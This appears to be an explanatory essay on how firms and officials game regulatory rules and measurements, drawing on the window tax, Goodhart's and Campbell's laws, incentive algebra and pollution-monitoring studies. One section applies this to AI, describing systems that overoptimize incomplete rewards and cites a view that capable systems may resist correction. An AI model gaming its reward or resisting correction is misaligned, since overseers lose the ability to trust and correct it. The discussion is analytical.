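# Regulating Firms and Institutions That Optimize Against Their Rules

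## Rules, tests and the organizations that work around them

Regulation is the attempt by a government or other authority to steer what people and organizations do by setting rules. Most rules rest on a specification, a written statement of what counts as acceptable, such as a speed limit, a safety test or a waiting-time target for hospitals. The people and firms subject to a specification have their own aims, and many look for the cheapest way to satisfy it, which may not be the way its writers intended.

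Britain's window tax, in force from 1696 to 1851, is an early and well-documented case. The government wanted richer households to pay more, but it had no easy way to measure wealth. An earlier tax had charged two shillings for every hearth, and people resented it because the collectors had to come indoors to count. Assessors could count windows from the street. From 1747, occupiers paid nothing for their windows if the house had nine or fewer, but sixpence for every window if it had ten to fourteen, so the tenth window added five shillings to the bill. The rate rose again at fifteen windows and at twenty.

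Schwab and Oates (2014), in *The Window Tax*, collected local tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 493 homes, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. They found that 18.9% of the homes had exactly nine windows, while only 4.3% had eight and the same share had ten. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses recorded over the next few years, 28.2% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses were in different counties, so local building habits might explain part of the difference, but they would not easily explain why only 5.3% of the later houses had six windows and 2.9% had eight.

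Owners bricked up existing windows to reduce their window tax, and builders left windows out of new houses. In Carlisle in 1781, a doctor traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families had given up nearly every window to reduce the tax.

### The parts of a constraint

The window tax had the same basic parts as a modern emissions limit or bank rule, and householders found ways around most of them.

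| Part | In the window tax | What householders did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what the rule-maker cares about | Charge people according to their wealth | Nothing; a family with a bricked-up window was as rich as before |
| Proxy: a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal | The number of windows | Bricked windows up, or built without them |
| Threshold: the value at which treatment changes | Ten, fifteen and twenty windows | Stopped at nine, fourteen or nineteen |
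| Test: how anyone finds out the value | A count from outside the house | Boarded up or camouflaged windows until the assessor had gone |
| Penalty | From 1747, twenty shillings for each window reopened without notice | Apparently cheated less |
| Checker: whoever runs the test | Local assessors | Bribed them |

Adam Smith thought the number of windows in a house was a bad proxy for the household's wealth. A country house that rented for ten pounds, he wrote, might have more windows than a London house that rented for five hundred. Alfred Marshall, writing more than a century later, considered windows a reasonable index of how lavishly a household lived. They disagreed about how well windows tracked wealth, but neither, as Schwab and Oates point out, discussed what people did to avoid the window tax. Bricking up a window is a separate problem, because it lowers the count without changing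 the household's wealth. This is usually called gaming, which means improving the score on a proxy without serving, or while harming, what the proxy stands for.

Even a proxy as simple as the number of windows in a house needed a definition, and Parliament never clearly defined a window. In 1848 a Cambridge professor paid window tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

A cluster of cases on the favorable side of a threshold does not show whether people changed the thing being measured or falsified the measurement. Schwab and Oates mention French army records with too many men just under the minimum height for conscription and too few just above it. Those measurements must have been wrong, because recruits could slouch or offer bribes but could not become shorter. In Ludlow, the reduction in windows was probably real, since the new fine was 20 to 40 times the tax on a window and Parliament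 had tightened the tax's administration at the same time.

### Three ways to write one

After choosing a goal, a rule-maker must decide what to require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts the options by whether the government intervenes at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

The government can prescribe the means, for example by ordering every factory to fit a certain filter. An inspector can easily check for the filter. The firm has little choice of method, but it does not have to achieve a particular result, and it no longer has a reason to look for a better or cheaper device.

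A regulator can instead prescribe the result and leave the method to the firm. This kind of rule is called a performance standard, and an emissions limit is the usual example. The firm may use any method, including ones the regulator would never have thought of. A performance standard depends on the government's ability to measure the output, and a firm can use its freedom to satisfy the measurement and little else. Volkswagen did this when it programmed cars to recognize an emissions test.

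Performance standards also vary in how closely they follow the goal. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) gives the example of plants beside a railway line. A loose standard requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view. A tight one requires a gap of at least three feet between plants and track. The loose standard is closer to the goal, but the railway and the inspector may disagree about what counts as a hazard. Anyone can check the tight standard with a tape measure, but distance is only a proxy for the goal, so a dry thicket four feet from the track complies even if it is a fire hazard.

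The remaining choice is to prescribe a management process. American meat inspectors used to rely on checking carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of their own production, set their own limits at the points where they could control those hazards, and keep records that inspectors may read. Firms can choose their method and, to a large extent, their level of control, but they cannot skip the analysis. Some rules of this type require even less. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a plan for using less of them, but not to follow it.

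Coglianese and Lazer argue that governments should regulate results where output is easy to measure, and the means firms use where firms are alike and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management rules where neither condition holds. Their argument is theoretical. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none. Regulations often mix the types. American passenger trains, for example, must have a particular kind of crash-absorbing design and must also absorb a set amount of the impact in a crash test.

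### Compliance, avoidance and evasion

Suppose a family in 1750 has twelve windows. If it pays the tax on all twelve, it complies. If it permanently bricks up three, it pays nothing and breaks no rule. This is avoidance, which follows the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. If it boards up three and reopens them after the assessor leaves, that is evasion, which breaks the rule and hides the breach. The law exempted granaries, and some householders stored a few sacks of grain in a room they lived in. This is a grey area, because someone would have to decide what counts as a granary.

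HMRC's *7. Tax gaps* (2025), a statistical release from the British tax authority, describes avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". People can also change their behavior to pay less tax without avoiding it in this sense. The British government's *No safe havens 2019* counts saving into a pension as legitimate planning, because savers are using the tax relief for the purpose Parliament intended. The same distinction applies in other areas of law. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* observes that when people change their conduct to escape a penalty, the law may have deterred them, but it has failed if the new conduct conflicts with its aims as much as the old conduct did.

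McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls the lawyerly form of avoidance "creative compliance" and gives an elaborate example. When the British government proposed to charge value added tax on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, paid the tax and, as a business, claimed it back. It then sold hot water to the residences, which was not taxed.

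In McBarnet's account, the legality of such a scheme is unsettled until a court rules on it, and many schemes succeed only because nobody contests them. A scheme that loses in court can still escape the label of fraud, since its users were at least arguing from the law. This makes the grey area attractive. It may also be larger than the terms "letter" and "spirit" suggest. *Constructing Compliance* objects that writers on the subject tend to assume everyone agrees on the core meaning of a rule, with doubt only at the edges.

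### In what sense a firm optimizes

An optimizer is anything that searches possible actions for those that score best on its own objective. Firms can closely fit this description when money is at stake. British employers pay national insurance contributions on salaries, and McBarnet reports that some in the financial sector began paying large bonuses in shares, which were exempt. The government extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognized exchange. Employers then switched to paying in fine wine, which is easy to sell but isn't traded on such an exchange.

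The description fails in other respects. A firm is made of people, and its engineers, lawyers and sales staff do not share a single objective. Some of its aims overlap with the regulator's. A food company, for example, will not last long if it makes its customers ill. Coglianese and Lazer note that managers may also miss changes that would both save money and benefit the public, because looking for them costs more than the expected gain. Managers may also "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough, an explanation Coglianese and Lazer take from the behavioral theory of the firm. For reasons like these, Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes an approach to regulation that stops treating firms as rational "black boxes" that calculate their response to penalties.

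British figures give some idea of how much tax goes unpaid deliberately. According to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), the authority collected 93.6% of the tax due that year. It attributes 35% of the shortfall to carelessness or negligence and 16% to error, so about half of the missing money was not withheld on purpose. Evasion accounts for 12%. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds criminal attacks and the hidden economy to reach 26% for all criminal behavior. HMRC's 2025 release attributed only 1% of the previous year's shortfall to avoidance and another 12% to differences over what the law means.

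These shares rest partly on assumptions and expert judgement, and HMRC often revises its totals. They are also based on the law as it stood each year, so they are a weak guide to how much money a better-written law would have raised. Still, they suggest that not every taxpayer constantly looks for loopholes. According to McBarnet, creative compliance requires both a motive to resist the law and the money or know-how to do so legally. The optimizer model probably works best for organizations that have both.

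### What it means for a rule to hold

The recurring question in the debate is whether a written specification can hold against an optimizer. "Hold" can mean at least three things: people do what the words require, the rule-maker gets what the rule was for, or the rule leaves things better on balance than no rule would.

The answers can differ for the same rule. After 1747 the text of the window tax seems to have held up fairly well, but the tax failed in its purpose if that was to charge by wealth. Assessors treated two rented flats of six windows each as one building of twelve, which fell hard on the poor. Whether the tax was worthwhile overall is less clear, because that depends on which other tax Parliament would have raised instead. It brought in money for a century and a half, much of it in wartime. Schwab and Oates simulated the choices of 1,000 households and estimated that, on top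 of the tax itself, the distortion cost them the equivalent of 13.6% of the revenue. Their estimate is based on what people would have paid for windows, so it leaves out infection among the neighbors.

A rule can also fail to achieve its purpose when no one games it. Coglianese describes an American case in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Regulators required medicine containers that children could not easily open, and companies supplied them. But adults struggled with the caps too, and many left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to write a standard that also tested whether adults could open the containers. Conversely, a speed limit that most drivers exceed by a little may still make them drive slower than they would without one.

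Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have turned to the history of regulation because ordinary engineering offers little experience with systems that search for weaknesses in their specifications. An engineer designs a bridge or a boiler to bear more than the expected load, and the margin works partly because steel and steam do not search for the weakest bolt. Firms do search for weaknesses in the rules they face, and so do AI systems trained to score well on a written reward or test. Regulators have spent centuries writing rules for organizations that do this, but whether their experience carries over to machines is a separate question.

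There are four competing views on how well rules work against organizations that try to get around them. One is that these organizations will find a way around any rule fixed in advance. This view is often summed up in Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, two maxims that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used to judge or control people. A second view is that rules work well enough when regulators measure the result they care about and make a breach cost more than it saves. A third is that officials and courts should judge conduct by the rule's purpose rather than its text. The last view is that an organization's own aims matter more than the rule, because whether a firm serves the rule's goal depends on whether it shares that goal, however loosely or tightly the rule is worded.

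## The view that any fixed rule will be worked around

Campbell's law comes from a social psychologist who wanted governments to measure more of what they did. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) tried to recruit researchers to a young field that tested whether public programs worked. He also warned of an obstacle, which he stated as two "pessimistic laws". The more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

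Campbell's example of both was police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that the police solve. Some American police departments came under pressure when their rate was low. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case, and nobody had an independent list to check against. This made the statistic unreliable. Campbell also cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. In those cases, the pressure to raise the clearance rate had also changed who was punished and for what.

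Schools in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued in their defense that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but stopped being good indicators once the score became the aim.

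Better drafting does not obviously solve the problem. The American army introduced its "body count" in Vietnam as a reform, because earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been huge and impossible to verify. The new figure included only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to rate battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell partly blamed this pressure for the massacre of civilians at My Lai. Soviet planners tried several measures of factory output, each of which had been a useful summary of production before it became a target. A nail factory made its largest nails when they set targets by weight, and its smallest when they set them by number.

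Campbell called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and he chose cases in which a measure had failed. His closest example to a controlled comparison is from Chicago, where officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with very few. People still trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

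He still thought governments should measure, but he wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corrupted indicators and to build similar safeguards into new programs. In Texarkana an outside evaluator had exposed the contractors, and in a later scheme in Seattle the teachers' union acted as the watchdog. He suggested using several imperfect indicators together, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway, an earlier writer on performance measures, doubted this would help. When a number conflicted with what staff, clients and neighbors reported, he wanted evaluators to treat it as suspect until they understood why. He also wanted them to judge policies and never individual administrators, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the measurement.

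Campbell also recommended studying indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is a weak example, since by his own account it had stayed accurate because little depended on it. The cost-of-living index is a better example because Campbell lists it among the statistics that governments were already using to make decisions, so something other than low stakes must have protected it.

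### Monetary targets and the regulatory dialectic

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, arrived at a similar maxim after a forecast failed. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank asked him whether the British demand for money was predictable. In 1970 he reported that it was, because the amount of money people held followed incomes and interest rates quite closely. This was true of both a narrow measure, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead.

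Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down. Goodhart attributed much of this to banks, now free to compete, offering very high rates on large deposits. Some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back into a bank, which raised £M3 although nobody had spent anything. The relationship for M1 held. Goodhart noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that they almost always failed worst for the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide. He turned this into a joke in a footnote to a 1975 conference paper. In the usual wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist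 Marilyn Strathern.

The British case is weaker support for the maxim than its fame suggests. The banks were competing for customers after the government had lifted its limits, and they had no particular interest in beating a target for £M3. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, and an oil shock and a property boom hit the economy in the same years. In a first-person account that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says he based the remark on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also says that authorities may overlook manipulation they see because they want to show that they met their target, which doesn't depend on firms being clever.

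Economists estimate how people respond to policy from data gathered under past policies. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people choose their responses to suit the policy they face, so a new policy will change the relationships that economists estimated. One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A firm that expects the credit to last will invest somewhat more, but one that expects it to disappear next year will hurry to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on could raise investment about 4.5 times as much as predicted by a model that assumed the credit was permanent.

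Lucas thought that stable, well-understood rules were the only policies whose effects economists could hope to predict, because people's responses to them would settle down. His argument counts against assuming that behavior will stay the same under a new rule, but he did not conclude that fixed rules fail. A rule-maker who works out people's responses in advance might still find a rule that works after they adapt.

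The American economist Edward Kane was less hopeful, because he thought of regulation as a sequence of moves, which he called the regulatory dialectic. *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (Kane, 2011) describes it in terms borrowed from the philosopher Hegel. A regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the thesis of the next round.

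Goodhart's memoir describes how British banks learned to work around a limit on their deposits. Late in 1973 the Bank of England restricted how fast banks could add interest-bearing deposits, a control that its staff nicknamed the "corset". The growth of £M3 slowed quickly, although the property boom was collapsing at about the same time. When the authorities reimposed the corset in 1976, the banks were better prepared and moved some of their business into forms that it did not cover. After Britain abolished exchange controls in 1979, banks could avoid the corset by doing business abroad, so the authorities removed it the next summer. Goodhart and his colleagues expected £M3 to jump by a little over 2% in a month as the hidden business came back. It rose by nearly 5%, which suggests that even the officials running the control had badly underestimated how much banks were avoiding it.

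Kane (1981) also proposed, in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, that bank managers adapt more efficiently on average than the managers of the several agencies that regulate them. When technology and markets change faster and become less certain, banks respond sooner and regulators later, until innovation can overwhelm traditional regulation. Kane offered this as a hypothesis to explain American banking in the 1960s and 1970s. Under this hypothesis, regulators may still keep up when little is changing.

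### The algebra of a bad measure

Economists can show why a rational agent games a measure and how much harm the gaming does. Standard theory predicted that employers would reward measurable output, yet many employees earn a flat wage even where good measures exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this by pointing out that most jobs have several parts. A bonus for one part makes people work harder at it and give less attention to the rest. If a school pays teachers for test results in basic skills, the best size for the bonus depends on how much time it takes away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. If those matter enough and compete strongly enough for the teacher's time, the best bonus in the model can even be negative.

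A simpler version of the algebra is closer to work by the economist George Baker that Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss. Suppose a firm can put effort into three actions, written as a list a = (a₁, a₂, a₃). The true value of its work is f·a, the sum of each effort multiplied by its worth in the list f. The regulator cannot observe this value. It observes a score, g·a, and pays the firm a bonus of b per point. The list g gives the number of points that each unit of effort adds to the score. Effort costs the firm |a|²/2, or half the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit of an action costs more than the last.

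The firm maximizes b(g·a) − |a|²/2 by choosing a = b·g. This choice does not depend on the list f, so the firm puts its effort wherever the score responds, whether or not the action is worth anything. The surplus, meaning the true value minus the cost of effort, is b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. The bonus cancels out because one side pays what the other receives. The surplus is largest when b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the regulator could reward true value directly, the surplus would be |f|²/2.

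Let f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 2). The first action is useful and counts toward the score. The second is just as useful but does not count. The third is useless but adds two points per unit of effort. The ideal surplus is 1.

| Bonus per point | Effort on the three actions | Score | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
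| 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The best possible bonus, 0.2, yields a tenth of the ideal surplus. Raising the bonus from 0.2 to 1 multiplies the score by five and turns a small gain into a large loss. A regulator who looked only at the score would think the larger bonus worked better.

The largest achievable surplus is always the ideal surplus multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, and Baker proposed using that cosine to gauge how well a measure fits its goal. The fit depends on whether the actions that raise the score also create value, including actions that nobody had a reason to take before the bonus, rather than on how closely the score and the value moved together before it.

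### The same argument about AI systems

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a related theorem about an AI system with an incomplete reward. In their model, a person cares about several features of a world with limited resources, but the system's reward includes only some of them. The theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any such reward indefinitely will make the person's situation arbitrarily bad.

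Suppose a system divides ten units of a resource between x and y for a person who values the result at ln x + ln y, so that halving either one is equally bad. The system's reward depends only on x. If it starts with one unit in x and nine in y, the value is about 2.2. Moving resources into x raises the value at first, to 3.2 when the two are equal. But the reward is still rising, so the system keeps moving resources into x. At 9.9 and 0.1 the value is about zero, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero. This collapse depends on the system being able to keep taking resources from y, and on the value having no lower limit as y shrinks.

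*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from results of this kind that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. A trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, because the model has limited capacity, the data are a finite sample, and training stops short of the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, since nobody can write out human preferences in full, so there is always some gap between the proxy and the goal.

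Whether the gap between a proxy and its goal matters depends on how often the gap is extreme. For example, someone might choose the highest-scoring candidate from a very large pool, where each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. If exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, the winner will probably be very good, and searching a larger pool helps. If exceptional error is more common, the winner's score is mostly error. Recent mathematical work that Maier and colleagues draw on distinguishes three cases. In the "benign" case, more optimization continues to help. In the "weak" case, the link between proxy and goal fades to nothing. In the "strong" case, the link turns negative and more optimization makes things worse.

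Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know in advance which case they are in, because knowing would require an exact description of the goal. They consider the strong case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, which could go wrong in many ways that the proxy does not cover. They also expect capable systems to resist correction, so a mistake might be irreversible. Their proposed limit could mean stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

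The mathematicians proved their results for particular families of probability distributions, so calling the strong case a default is a judgment about which family reality resembles. The proposal is also hard to apply if nobody can locate the breaking point, because a developer cannot tell whether a limit comes before it. A cautious developer might still prefer an early limit to none, but the mathematics does not show where to put it.

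### What the results depend on

In the worked example, the surplus is low because the score omits the second action and because the third is a cheap way to raise the score. If auditors made the third action four times as costly for the firm, the best surplus would rise from 0.1 to 0.25. If they stopped it altogether, the surplus would be 0.5. Adding a second indicator that recorded only the second action would instead raise the surplus from 0.1 to 0.6 without any auditors. If the regulator added this indicator and auditors stopped the third action, the firm would do exactly what the regulator wanted, and the surplus would reach the ideal of 1, before subtracting the cost of the auditors.

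These are roughly Campbell's outside watchdog and multiple indicators. The example also gives some support to Ridgway's doubts, because adding measures helps little when the same action inflates them all. If the third action inflated the second indicator as much as the first, the best surplus with two indicators would be about 0.11.

The algebra also supports keeping incentives small, rather than dropping them, when the measure is poor. In the table, any bonus between 0 and 0.4 is better than none. More generally, a small enough bonus helps whenever f·g is positive, because its benefit grows in proportion to b while the cost of effort grows with b², which is much smaller when b is small. The exception is gaming that does real damage. If each unit of the third action also destroyed half a unit of value, f·g would be zero and so would the best bonus. The body count was probably an even worse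 measure than that.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found another case in which no bonus is best. They assumed that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay because they like it, and will divide their time as the employer asks. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes, and a careless job is worthless. Without a bonus, the contractor is willing to spend time on both speed and care. Even a tiny bonus for speed gives the contractor a reason to spend all of that time on speed. A flat fee is better only because the contractor would take some care without a bonus. If a firm would do nothing for the regulator's goal unless paid, a weak incentive is still better than none.

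Businesses seem to act on this reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food chains typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. They argue that a franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, whereas a salaried manager does not. The contrast is consistent with their theory but doesn't test it directly. If they are right, strong incentives can be safe when the agent bears the loss from neglecting whatever the measure leaves out.

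The remaining assumption is that the rule never changes. Suppose the firm in the example does not know about the third action at first. A bonus of 1 is then the best choice and produces a surplus of 0.5 a year. Once the firm discovers the third action, the same bonus produces −1.5 a year until the regulator cuts it to 0.2. Each year of loss cancels three years of surplus, so the original bonus is worth having only if the regulator reacts in less than a third of the time the firm took to discover the action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise found that a person who can update an incomplete reward as the system acts can do better than one who must set it permanently at the start. Kane would accept that revision helps, but he expected regulators to take longer to revise their rules when markets were changing fastest.

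## The view that rules hold when results are measured and breaches are costly

Many of the measures Campbell described, including clearance rates and body counts, came from the people they were used to judge. On a more optimistic view, most gaming of this kind results from poor measurement or enforcement, not from fixed rules as such. A rule should hold if someone other than the regulated party measures the result the rule-maker cares about, and if the regulated party loses more than it gains by breaking the rule.

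### When a breach pays

The usual starting point is a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, which Becker (1974) reprinted in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, a breach pays if

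gain > p × f

where p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the breach, and f is the penalty.

Suppose a factory saves $100,000 a year by switching off its filters. The fine is $400,000, and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year. The expected fine is $40,000, so the factory gains an average of $60,000 a year by breaking the rule. The regulator can stop this by catching more than a quarter of offenders or by raising the fine above $1 million.

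Raising the fine looks cheaper than catching more offenders, because inspectors need salaries. Becker noted that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and get the same number of offenses for less money. This would favor a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. But in state-level data on seven American felonies, the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on offending than the severity of the punishment. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when they think the penalty is too harsh, and some fines have backfired.

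A fine also cannot take more than the firm has. If the factory's owners can pay at most $600,000, the expected fine at a detection rate of 10% is at most $60,000, however large the legal penalty. Inspectors would have to catch more than one offender in six to make the breach unprofitable. Large penalties therefore deter least when firms are small, heavily indebted, or able to do far more damage than they could pay for.

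In Becker's model, the government sets p, the chance of being caught, through its spending on police and courts. An optimizing firm will try to change p too. Suppose better inspections catch 30% of offenders, but the factory can pay an auditor $30,000 for a clean report that cuts its chance of being caught to 5%.

| Situation | Chance of a fine | Fine | Expected fine | Bribe | Average profit from the breach |
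|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few inspections | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | 0 | $60,000 |
| More inspections | 30% | $400,000 | $120,000 | 0 | −$20,000 |
| More inspections, bribed auditor | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Bribed auditor, doubled fine | 5% | $800,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Once a firm can buy a favorable audit, even doubling the fine does not restore compliance. The regulator would do better to make auditors harder to corrupt.

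Becker did not think that a good policy would stop every offense. He wrote society's loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

where O is the number of offenses and D is the harm they do, minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishing them, and b is about zero for fines, because the money only changes hands, but above one for prison. The cheapest total usually leaves some offenses unpunished. In Becker's sense, a rule can be working well while a fair number of people break it.

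### Who reports the number

Tax returns offer a good test because only the taxpayer reports some income, while an employer or bank reports other income directly to the tax authority. *Unwilling or unable to cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

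The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by someone else, but substantial evasion on income reported only by the taxpayer. The earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that they alone reported, and had no effect on the rest. A likely explanation is that the tax authority can compare a declared salary with the employer's report, so leaving it out is almost certain to fail. The severity of Danish penalties is a less likely explanation, since the same authority enforced the rules on both kinds of income. The audits probably understated the difference in evasion, because auditors cannot find all the cash that people hide.

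A third party is much less useful if the regulated firm chooses and pays it. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and many of them hire a private firm to do it. On paper the penalties were severe, since the state pollution board could close a plant, cut off its water and electricity, or decertify a dishonest auditor. But auditors and plants both said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Properly auditing a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

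Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly selected half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied each auditor's pay to how closely its readings matched the engineers', paying the least accurate quarter 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

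Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously clean result. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and checked them. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved, rather than just bringing in more honest auditors.

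About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the others. The dirtiest plants, which in practice faced the board's harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. The experiment changed only the chance that the board would learn how much a plant really polluted, and left the penalties the same.

Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying extra for a good report, and repeat readings would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win their next client. The new fee was nearly twice the 24,000 rupees that other plants said they were paying, and a state that copied the reform would have to cover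 the difference.

### When and where the monitor runs

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to decide whether counties meet the national limits on particulate pollution, or tiny particles in the air. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal highway money. Many of the monitors run only one day in six, on dates the EPA publishes before the year begins.

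Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to observe the air on the other five days. Around monitors on this schedule, particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and Zou found none around sites that measured every day.

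Local governments seem to have contributed. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on days when the monitors were running. These warnings ask residents to cut polluting activities. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers. The industry pollutes heavily and often has spare capacity, so its factories can presumably choose when to slow down.

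An average gap of 1.6% is fairly small. Zou's evidence also suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days without making up for it on the others, so even this weak monitoring reduced pollution somewhat. The 7% gap is more worrying because it appeared when a reading was most likely to decide whether the county passed. Closing it by measuring every day would have raised the annual cost per site from about $21,000 to $41,000, adding roughly $12 million a year across the roughly 600 sites on the one-in-six schedule. Random, unannounced dates would make gaming harder without more measurements, but the EPA had chosen a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

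Local officials can also affect when pollution is measured by not running the monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines a monitor in Jersey City that officials may have deliberately shut down during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. The monitor took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued pollution alerts. Monitors could typically miss up to 25% of their required data each quarter, and federal regulators ignored the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was no worse then than on other days.

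Chinese local officials used to have more direct control over their pollution readings. Their promotion depended partly on meeting targets. Their own environmental bureaus collected the data and sent it to the central government without an outside check, so they could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From 2012 the government began connecting the monitors to a network that transmitted readings in real time and flagged stations whose results did not match those of nearby stations.

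Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after automation. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to ten micrometers across, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, about 35% of the average reading after automation. Satellite measurements did not jump, so the air was almost certainly no dirtier than before. The instruments for PM10 had not changed either, so officials had probably been underreporting. Separate estimates for 74 cities showed statistically significant underreporting in 33 of them.

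Automated monitoring gave governments better data on air pollution, but officials did not cut pollution evenly across their cities. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that local governments responded to automation by concentrating on the areas near the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. Residents near a monitor got cleaner air, but the goal was cleaner air throughout the city.

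### A meter in every smokestack

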